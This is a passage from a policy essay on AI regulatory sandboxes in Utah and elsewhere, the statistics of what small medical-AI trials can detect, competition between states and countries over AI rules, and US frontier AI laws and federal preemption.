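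The agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office can grant two 12-month extensions. All other laws still apply. For example, Utah has agreed not to take certain licensing action against Legion Health for letting AI renew psychiatric prescriptions, but patients who are harmed can still sue. ElizaChat makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. If the app strays into therapy that only a licensed professional may provide, the company gets 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat*.

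Companies that renew prescriptions report to the office every month. Legion's reports must include the renewals its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or injuries. The law requires the office to audit each company, and the office can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

By October 2026 at least seven companies had agreements. ElizaChat, the dental company Dentacor and the prescription-renewal service Doctronic came first, followed by Legion. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually run without a human reviewing each decision. The office also signed contracts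 with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two large health systems, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Nolla Health's acne pilot starts under the strictest rules because its AI diagnoses patients and chooses a treatment. Two doctors must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Nolla can apply to switch to weekly after-the-fact reviews only if the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and, over hundreds of cases, the AI never misses a condition that should have stopped it. If a patient is severely injured, every case goes back to human review.

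### What Doctronic's trial has found

Doctronic's system asks patients about their health, checks their prescription history, and recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

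At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would accept about 655 of those recommendations, and neither doctor would accept about 22. The system would refer the other 280 requests to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overly cautious.

These numbers are encouraging for a new system, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. A renewal also counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, which is a generous test, though doctors do disagree. The office has started an independent review.

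A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the doctor might not know about it either, and the two would agree on the wrong answer. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a pharmacy's dispensing record can leave out, including recent blood tests, a new diagnosis and a pregnancy. To find these mistakes, someone would have to compare the decisions with patients' full medical records or follow the patients afterwards.

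In an earlier update on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left measuring most of them to later phases. It had heard that patients liked that they could use the service at any hour and in several languages. These advantages are plausible, but the main hope is that easier renewals will lead more people to keep taking their medicine, which the trial had not yet tested.

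So far, Utah has learned more from the trial about Doctronic's product than about the state's rule that a doctor must make the decision. A doctor still checks every case, so nobody can observe what happens without one.

### Who taught the regulator?

Utah has changed the trial's terms. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could apply after 250 prescriptions of any kind to stop having doctors check each renewal in advance. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs. The office also removed two drugs from the list, one of them flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In the memorandum, it proposed screening questions for patients on blood thinners and told Doctronic to drop a clause saying nobody could hold the company liable for malpractice.

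Most of these sensible changes didn't come from the trial's data. The office found the malpractice clause by reading Doctronic's terms of service. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly objected to some of the drugs. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the fact and called for the state to suspend the pilot at once. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

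The state kept the pilot going but set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals. Utah would have learned much of this sooner if it had consulted the board before the launch. But the live trial gave doctors a reason to read the details, and the published agreement gave them something specific to criticise. Such criticism may be one of the more reliable ways regulators learn from sandboxes.

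The memorandum also reveals a conflict of interest, because an office whose purpose is to run trials will tend to value continuing them. The office considered making Doctronic obtain a patient's medical record, or hold a free video appointment, before any renewal. It admitted that missing information matters most for chronic diseases, which Doctronic's patients have. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement could have shut many of them out. The office reached a reasonable compromise, recommending that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and note why any refused, partly because the trial would then produce more data.

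Like China's test sites, Doctronic's users may be unrepresentative. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias", since people who choose to renew a prescription through a chatbot may be younger, healthier or more careful than those who don't. Doctors also check every decision during the trial, which is more attention than the service will get later.

### Which laws followed?

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five recent laws that the office supported. One created the office. The others cover mental health chatbots, disclosure of AI in consumer transactions, deepfakes, and moving personal data between social media services. The office doesn't credit any of them to the results of a trial.

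The mental health law passed in 2025 is the closest candidate. It limits what chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. But ElizaChat signed its agreement only in December 2024, so its pilot could hardly have produced much evidence before the law passed. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes other work the office did that year, including panels, focus groups and a survey of licensed professionals. The office also studied how therapists use AI and published guidance for them. These methods apparently shaped the law more than the pilot did, and the office could use them without exempting any company.

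The ElizaChat pilot was meant to show how well an app can spot a teenager at risk and alert a trusted adult. The office's page about it describes parental consent, risk checks and regular reports, but gives no outcome data.

It's too early to say that the prescription trials have failed to improve the law. Doctronic's first results came out in May 2026, after that year's regular legislative session, so legislators can first act on them in a regular session in 2027. By law, the office must send legislators a report each year with its findings and any legislation it recommends.

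The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the programme, wants Utah to use early results to set performance standards and then give the same waiver to every company that meets them. For example, any prescription service that kept its error rate below a fixed limit could operate, even if it had not negotiated with the office.

### Texas, Britain and the European Union

Texas opened a similar programme in January 2026. Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, a law firm's guide for healthcare companies, describes it as offering legal protection and limited market access. A company can normally stay for up to 36 months, about as long as Utah allows with both extensions. It must report on its system's performance every quarter, and the agency in charge reports to the legislature. The programme has had less time than Utah's to produce results.

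In October 2025, the British government proposed an *AI Growth Lab*, which would temporarily change rules in several industries so that companies could test AI products under supervision. The government asked whether to run the lab centrally or leave it to existing regulators, and how to make successful changes permanent. Because Parliament writes most of these rules, ministers might be able to turn a good trial into a better law more quickly than Utah's office can, though much would depend on who decides whether a trial succeeded.

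In the EU's sandboxes, by contrast, companies get advice and supervision while they develop a system. Regulators won't fine them for breaking the AI Act if they follow the agreed plan and guidance in good faith, but companies still have to pay for any harm they cause. Because the Act mostly continues to apply, regulators can learn from these trials how companies might comply with it, but the trials are less suited to showing whether society would be better off without one of its requirements. Spain started early with 12 high-risk systems and used the work to write practical guides for other companies, although the rules stayed the same.

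EU countries originally had to open their sandboxes by 2 August 2026, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*. The current deadline is a year later.

Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) summarises a comparison of 16 AI-relevant sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions, based on official documents. Regulatory learning was a stated goal of all 16 programmes, and 13 considered benefits to society when choosing participants. But businesses were the largest group in every programme that published its participants, including those that also accepted other organisations. No programme explicitly admitted individuals or informal groups.

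A regulator that only meets companies won't find out whether a hospital charity, or a volunteer who builds a free medical chatbot, causes different problems from a company with lawyers and investors. Utah's application guide mentions individuals, but few people could write a 50-page proposal and insure themselves against malpractice. Ganesh and colleagues suggest judging applicants by their project instead of their type of organisation, and helping smaller applicants with oversight. Their comparison covers the programmes' aims and whom they admit, but it doesn't measure how much any regulator learned or how many rules changed as a result.

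### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. States cannot waive those regulations. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would manage the programme.

A waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it for a total of ten. Applicants would have to explain the benefits, the foreseeable risks, and how they planned to reduce those risks. Companies in the sandbox would have to disclose their participation and notify regulators of any harm within 72 hours. They could still face civil lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

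Supporters of the bill think old federal rules block useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that developers need room to test and launch products without outdated or inflexible rules holding them back. The chip designer Arm said in *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, a collection of endorsements, that a transparent waiver process would reduce uncertainty. The supporters' argument has some force, because a state trial can't be used to test whether a federal rule is worth keeping.

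Critics object mainly to how the waivers would work. According to an advocacy group's summary quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, a company would get its waiver automatically if an agency didn't act on the application within 90 days. The director of the White House office could also overrule an agency's denial, and could use a fast track to recommend that Congress repeal or amend the rule. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which describes the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation in the name of innovation.

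The fast track to Congress could be the most useful part of the bill because it would connect trial results to the rules, and Utah's experience suggests that this connection is weak. But the fast track would help only if the results were worth acting on. An agency that misses a deadline may be short of staff, so its silence is no evidence that a waiver is safe. Ten years is also very long for a trial. Companies would build businesses around the exemption, and ending it would hurt them whatever the data showed. The critics are right on these points, and shorter waivers that required an agency's consent would address much of their criticism.

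The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on 10 September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A narrower dispute has started over "AI Innovation Labs" in the CLARITY Act, a financial bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* announced a joint letter against them in September 2026.

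### What a trial cannot detect

If a company's AI handles 300 prescriptions without seriously harming anyone, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1%.

If each use has a chance *p* of causing harm and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

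| Uses with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,250 | about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Legion's agreement requires a doctor to check the first 250 renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Even if none of these 1,250 renewals led to serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be about 1 in 420. At that rate, a million renewals a year would lead to about 2,400 cases of serious harm. The true rate may be far lower, but Utah couldn't establish that from the trial alone.

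Legion can also pass the first stage with up to four disagreements in 250 cases, because doctors must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. The true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 3.6%. Most disagreements wouldn't injure anyone, but doctors and the AI can also agree on a dangerous mistake.

The calculation supports Utah's change to Doctronic's agreement. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group would have only 25. Even if none of those 25 caused harm, the true rate of harm for that group could still be as high as about 11%. Requiring 250 in each group lowers that limit to 1.2%.

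Comparing an AI with human doctors takes many more cases. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 1 renewal out of 1,000 and the AI makes half as many errors. A trial would need about 47,000 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A state could run a trial that large for a popular service, but not for most of the products that companies bring to a sandbox.

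The rule of three also assumes that every harm is detected. If auditors check a random 10% of cases, and nobody would notice the harm otherwise, it takes about 300,000 uses to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that all the uses come from the same system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. That might help patients, but a tuned system may make different mistakes, so the earlier cases are weaker evidence about its safety.

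Some harms appear only when a product is widely used. In a small pilot, pharmacists and doctors still know how to do the work themselves and have time to catch mistakes. If most prescription renewals in a country went through one AI system, a faulty update could give thousands of patients the wrong drug on the same day, and there might be too few doctors still handling renewals to notice. Other harms take longer to appear than a trial lasts. A twelve-month pilot can't reveal damage that shows up only after a patient has spent five years on a medicine they should have stopped taking.

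Counting ordinary uses is also a poor way to judge what an attacker could do. Most people in a pilot want their medicine and have no reason to trick the software, while an attacker will search for the one request in a million that works and then repeat it. Doctronic's monthly reports described no serious incidents, but red-teamers hired to attack its system found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, which is fair, but that judgment doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

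A million harmless conversations with a frontier model would be little evidence that it couldn't help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators need evidence from people who try to break the model's safeguards before release, and even a failed attack shows only that those testers didn't find a way past them. Utah's office follows a similar principle in medicine. It is less willing to allow a trial when a mistake would be more serious or harder to undo.

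## Does competition strengthen or weaken protection?

Utah may find it hard to stay cautious when other states want the same companies. A company that dislikes Utah's paperwork can apply to Texas instead. Whether governments weaken their rules in response depends mostly on how easily companies can escape a strict rule by moving, and on who gets hurt if a lax one fails.

### When cutting the rules pays

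People who expect a race to the bottom point out that a jurisdiction that hosts an AI company gets the jobs and taxes but may suffer only part of the harm the company causes. Those who expect a race to the top reply that a company must obey the rules of every market it sells in, wherever it has its offices.

Suppose two states share an industry worth 10, and each gets 5 when their rules are equally strict. A state with lax rules causes harm of 2 to its own residents and 2 to its neighbour's. If only one state is lax, some business moves there. The table shows State A's payoff if 3 units of business would move and if 1 would.

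| State A's rules | State B's rules | A's payoff if 3 units move | A's payoff if 1 unit moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5 | 5 |
| Lax | Strict | 6 | 4 |
| Strict | Lax | 0 | 2 |
| Lax | Lax | 1 | 1 |

If 3 units would move, State A gains by cutting its rules whether State B is strict (6 instead of 5) or lax (1 instead of 0). State B reasons the same way, so both cut their rules and each ends up with 1 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had stayed strict. If only 1 unit would move, a state loses 1 by cutting its rules whatever its neighbour does, so both stay strict.

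In this example, a state cuts its rules whenever the business it would win is worth more than the harm to its own residents. It ignores the harm to its neighbour, so it would make the same decision whether that harm was 2 or 200.

Voters can strengthen protection by holding politicians responsible for local harm. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. In 2026 fourteen states passed similar laws, eight of them under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Most of these states had no big chatbot developer to lose, so they risked little by protecting local children.

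A large market's rules can also raise protection elsewhere. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year in California, where new safeguards would cost it $10 million. Extending them to its other customers would cost another $5 million, while keeping a separate version without them would cost $8 million. The company would therefore use the safeguards everywhere. If a separate version cost only $2 million, the company would sell two versions, and customers elsewhere would gain nothing. If it earned only $9 million in California, it would leave the state.

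Companies can often vary software cheaply by state, for example by showing a warning label only to users in one state. But training a second frontier model for one state would be far too expensive. Rules about how a developer trains and tests its models are therefore more likely to spread to other states than rules about what users see.

### Evidence from older industries

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and finance. It argues that a regulatory race requires companies to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. It finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

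This is good evidence against assuming that every difference between two states' rules will start a race. It is less reassuring about what would happen without a common minimum, because the behavior of states that have had one for decades doesn't show how far they would otherwise have gone. Swire argues that competition between American states over pollution would produce significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

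Corporate law comes closest to meeting both conditions. An American company can incorporate in Delaware without moving any employees there, and incorporation fees fund a large part of the state's budget. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of attracting business by favouring managers, who choose where to incorporate, over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so managers had a reason to choose law that protected shareholders.

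The data haven't settled the argument. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines 2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2004) found the advantage only among small companies, and not after 1996. *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar 2002) argued that most states other than Delaware weren't trying to compete.

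Some states are now trying to draw companies away from Delaware. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and other companies threatened to leave. In 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling owner. Defenders of the change thought it cleared up confusion the courts had created, but it also looks a lot like the race Cary described.

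Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument doesn't help much with catastrophic AI risk. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares in badly governed companies, but the victims of an engineered epidemic have no shares to sell and usually no dealings with the developer.

The best-known race to the top concerns car exhaust. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named the *California effect* after the state's strict emission standards. Federal law let California keep those standards and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers didn't want to give up such a large market, and in 1990 Congress brought national standards close to California's. Vogel also found that German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter European standards that would be harder on their French and Italian rivals.

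California's rule applied to every car sold in the state, so a carmaker couldn't have avoided it by moving a factory to Nevada. But if a rule covers only the smoke from a factory's own chimney, the factory could escape it by moving and perhaps still sell its goods in the state it left. So AI rules should hold up best when they apply to any developer that serves local customers, and worst when they apply only to developers based in the state.

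Magnuson's *The Race to the Middle* argues that states gravitate towards mediocre but satisfactory law. More is known about how a familiar rule works, companies prefer rules they already know, and compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them. A state with a mainstream rule is also less likely to prompt federal intervention. This theory fits the recent state laws on frontier AI better than a race to the top or a race to the bottom does.

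### Competition between countries

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that the "race to AI" between countries was also producing a "race to AI regulation". Clear rules can reduce legal uncertainty and make people more willing to use a product, so a government might regulate partly to help its own industry. Governments may also want other countries to copy their laws. Fox (2000), in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, described a similar race to provide the world's model for competition law. On this view, some countries compete by regulating more.

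Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold see a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. For example, if a country's copyright law restricts training on books only when the training happens there, a developer can train its model abroad. The country can instead apply its law to every model sold locally, as the EU has tried to do, but if fifty countries do that, one model has to satisfy fifty copyright laws. Lancieri and co-authors think countries with similar interests may therefore form clubs with common rules.

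In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) is more worried about a race to the bottom. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri thinks governments that accept this belief are wrong to expect deregulation to bring a lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security.

Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gave up safeguards for such a lead might soon lose the lead too. This is a strong argument against expecting a permanent advantage. It is less persuasive to people who expect AI to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of shrinking.

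Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. But the United States attracts far more private AI investment than the more heavily regulated EU. Regulation may not explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't support Abiri's claim.

Abiri thinks governments overestimate what they gain by cutting their rules and underestimate the harm to their own people. If so, a government that understood its own interests would keep strict rules even while its rivals cut theirs. But if governments are right about the gains, each will cut its rules even though all of them end up worse off. Abiri's advice not to compete in this way would then fail unless countries had an agreement they could enforce.

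American policy in 2026 gives Abiri's view some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration's approach changed after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws. The administration had promised to remove burdensome regulation, but it briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release, then settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Federal evaluators, who already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to test those from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release too. The government apparently became more willing to supervise AI when it threatened American computers, though not enough to make the scheme compulsory.

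### Why did Europe delay?

The EU may have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because of competitive pressure, or just because the law was badly planned. The missing technical standards favour the second explanation, because without them companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The duties on general-purpose models also favour it, because they began on schedule in August 2025 even though they fall on the developers that countries most want to attract. If Europe had been cutting rules to win those developers over, it would probably have started with these duties.

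Other evidence does suggest competitive pressure. In his 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people sue over harm from AI. Missing standards can't explain the withdrawal, because the directive concerned evidence in court and didn't depend on standards.

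The most likely explanation is that late standards made some delay necessary, while worries about competitiveness made a long one easier to accept. This is a mild case of competition weakening protection. The high-risk rules mainly cover products such as hiring software, so most of the harm from the delay falls on Europeans.

The delay also weakens the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, who coined the term, argues that the EU can set rules for the world when its market is large, its regulators are capable, its standards are strict, companies can't avoid the rules by moving, and making separate versions of a product for different markets costs too much. The last condition often isn't met for AI products. A company can release a product in the United States and delay it in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

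Governments have also become less eager to copy the high-risk rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 law, the American law most similar to them, before it took effect. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, shares some of the EU's approach but has much lower penalties.

More of the Brussels effect seems to remain for frontier models. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including the EU's code of practice, six American state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. A developer can therefore write one framework and use most of it in both the EU and the United States.

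But companies may have done more than the EU to bring about this agreement. Leading developers promised similar steps at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the EU wrote its code. The American bills also leave out much of what is distinctive in the EU's rules. They cover catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, while the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

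### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on frontier developers. All three followed the failure of a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047. The table gives their order and two of the most disputed requirements.

| Law or bill | What the governor did | Outside evaluation | Ability to shut a model down |
|---|---|---|---|
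| California SB 1047 | Vetoed it, September 2024 | Required | Required |
| California SB 53 | Signed it, September 2025 | Optional | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed it, December 2025 | Optional | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed it, July 2026 | Required | Not required |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. Its fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws therefore exclude most start-ups.

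New York's law usually requires faster reporting than California's. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. New York gives them 72 hours in either case. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so the company may worry more about the publicity.

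Illinois will be the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Because the same few developers sell in all three states, the strictest part of each law can affect the whole country. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours has little to gain from waiting the further 12 days that California allows. Once auditors have examined its safety practices for Illinois, customers in Ohio benefit too. This is the California effect, but no single state leads, because each can add a requirement the others lack.

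### Did the later states learn anything?

The laws became weaker before they became stronger. California's legislators gave up SB 1047's liability for developers and its "kill switch". The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An early version of RAISE had also required outside evaluation. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

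Lobbying was enough to get these changes, so companies didn't have to threaten to move. CSIS concludes that the most ambitious bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The result looks like Magnuson's race to the middle, with companies influencing how strict the middle is.

Illinois then raised the standard by requiring audits. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which are expected to include external evaluators and wider incident reporting (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Illinois may have influenced him, but recent hacking incidents probably mattered too. Either way, the state with the most frontier developers was considering stricter rules, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom.

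New York can't have learned from SB 53's results, because its governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026. Illinois had about six months of Californian experience to study, but probably too few incidents to draw conclusions from. Legislators could instead learn about the politics, namely which requirements a governor would sign and which ones companies would fight.

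R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives a clearer case of copying without learning. In 2025 California's legislature required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom soon asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, warning of unintended consequences and threats to privacy. The idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. The institute opposes most such rules, but the example supports its complaint that states copy each other too quickly.

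Copying is easier to defend in laws on frontier models. These laws mostly require developers to write down and publish what they do, so a mistake in the template is unlikely to be a disaster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory transparency can stop a company from quietly abandoning a promise, but it does much less about a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it.

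Even when results arrive, comparing the three states will be difficult. A researcher can compare hiring tools in two states because different employers use them under different rules. But a frontier developer's safety practices are usually the same in Illinois and California, so if the audits prevent an accident, they prevent it in both states and the two records will look identical. Researchers would have to compare developers before and after the audits began, and the models would also be changing during that time.

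States could learn more by sharing what developers tell them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports between states. This seems like a cheap way to help states notice when an incident that looks minor in one state has also happened in others.

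### Colorado moves the other way

Colorado weakened its rules, and competition may have played some part. When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law, he said he was concerned about its effect on the state's technology industry. But the law covered companies that made important decisions about people in Colorado, so a company couldn't escape it by moving to Utah unless it also gave up its Colorado customers.

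The decisive pressure came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against Colorado in April 2026. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case against the state (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. The governor signed the replacement law in May.

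PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the state's replacement law as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world results. That is partly right, because Colorado kept much of its goal. The new law judges bias by existing civil rights laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, and those laws already restrict what employers can do. But Colorado gave up some of the means of detecting failures. Companies no longer have to look for bias in advance, and an applicant whom a biased system rejects may never find out why.

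Colorado therefore shows how one lawsuit, with federal support, can end a state's experiment before it produces any results. It isn't a good example of states racing each other to the bottom.

### Who should make the rules?

Opponents of separate state laws mostly object to their cost. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law should displace state laws because a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A patchwork is a serious problem for a small company that sells hiring software in thirty states and needs a lawyer to read thirty laws. The objection is much weaker against SB 53 and RAISE, which have similar requirements and place their fullest duties on very large companies.

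A better argument is that if developers follow California's rules everywhere, Californian legislators are in effect governing people in Ohio who can't vote for them. Frazier complained to Congress about "unneighborly" state laws that could hold back AI for all Americans. A state that delays a useful product nationwide arguably fails Brandeis's condition that state experiments not put the rest of the country at risk. But lax rules can also be unneighborly, and an epidemic that spreads to other states is much worse than a delayed product.

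Supporters of letting states regulate AI reply that Congress has offered little in place of the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, argues that state laws show broad agreement about what Americans want. Both Republican and Democratic states have passed chatbot laws, which supports Hayden's argument, although states that agree on a goal can still write incompatible requirements.

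President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission to challenge those laws, and agencies to use federal funding as leverage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the order itself doesn't preempt any state law. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

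In July the FTC proposed a policy statement aimed at laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's is invalid to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns that this argument might apply even to Colorado's narrower replacement law.

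The theory looks weak. The International Center for Law & Economics, which often criticises regulation, points out that no court has read the FTC Act as displacing all state consumer protection law. It also knows of no state AI law that would force a company to break the FTC Act. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the commission to drop the statement because they think it rests on the false assumption that AI outputs are naturally neutral and reliable. Even a final statement would only be the FTC's opinion, and judges could disagree with it.

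Companies can also argue that state laws burden trade between states so heavily that they violate the Constitution. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Under its proposal, Congress would govern the national AI market and states would punish harmful uses within their borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike would probably also have a good chance of being upheld.

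In December 2026, states could still regulate frontier developers, and only Congress could quickly settle whether they would keep that power. A House draft that June would have blocked some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but the main federal bills no longer override stricter state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard could follow.

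A federal minimum would allow states to add requirements like Illinois's audits. A single standard that states may not exceed would save companies money, but it would stop any state from correcting a federal rule that turned out to be too weak.

The law on car exhaust offers a compromise. A state can follow the federal standard or copy California's, but it can't invent a third. So carmakers never have to build more than two versions of a car, and California can still try something stricter. For AI, Congress could let any state adopt either the federal rule or one approved stricter alternative. This would give up most of the variety that supporters of competition want. But there are only a handful of frontier developers to observe, so no one would learn much more from fifty different rules than from two.

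## Companies that change the law by acting first

In its older legal sense, regulatory entrepreneurship means launching a product that a rule may forbid, without waiting for Congress or a state to change the rule. The company tries to win customers quickly, so that officials must choose between changing the law and taking the product away.

### How Uber did it

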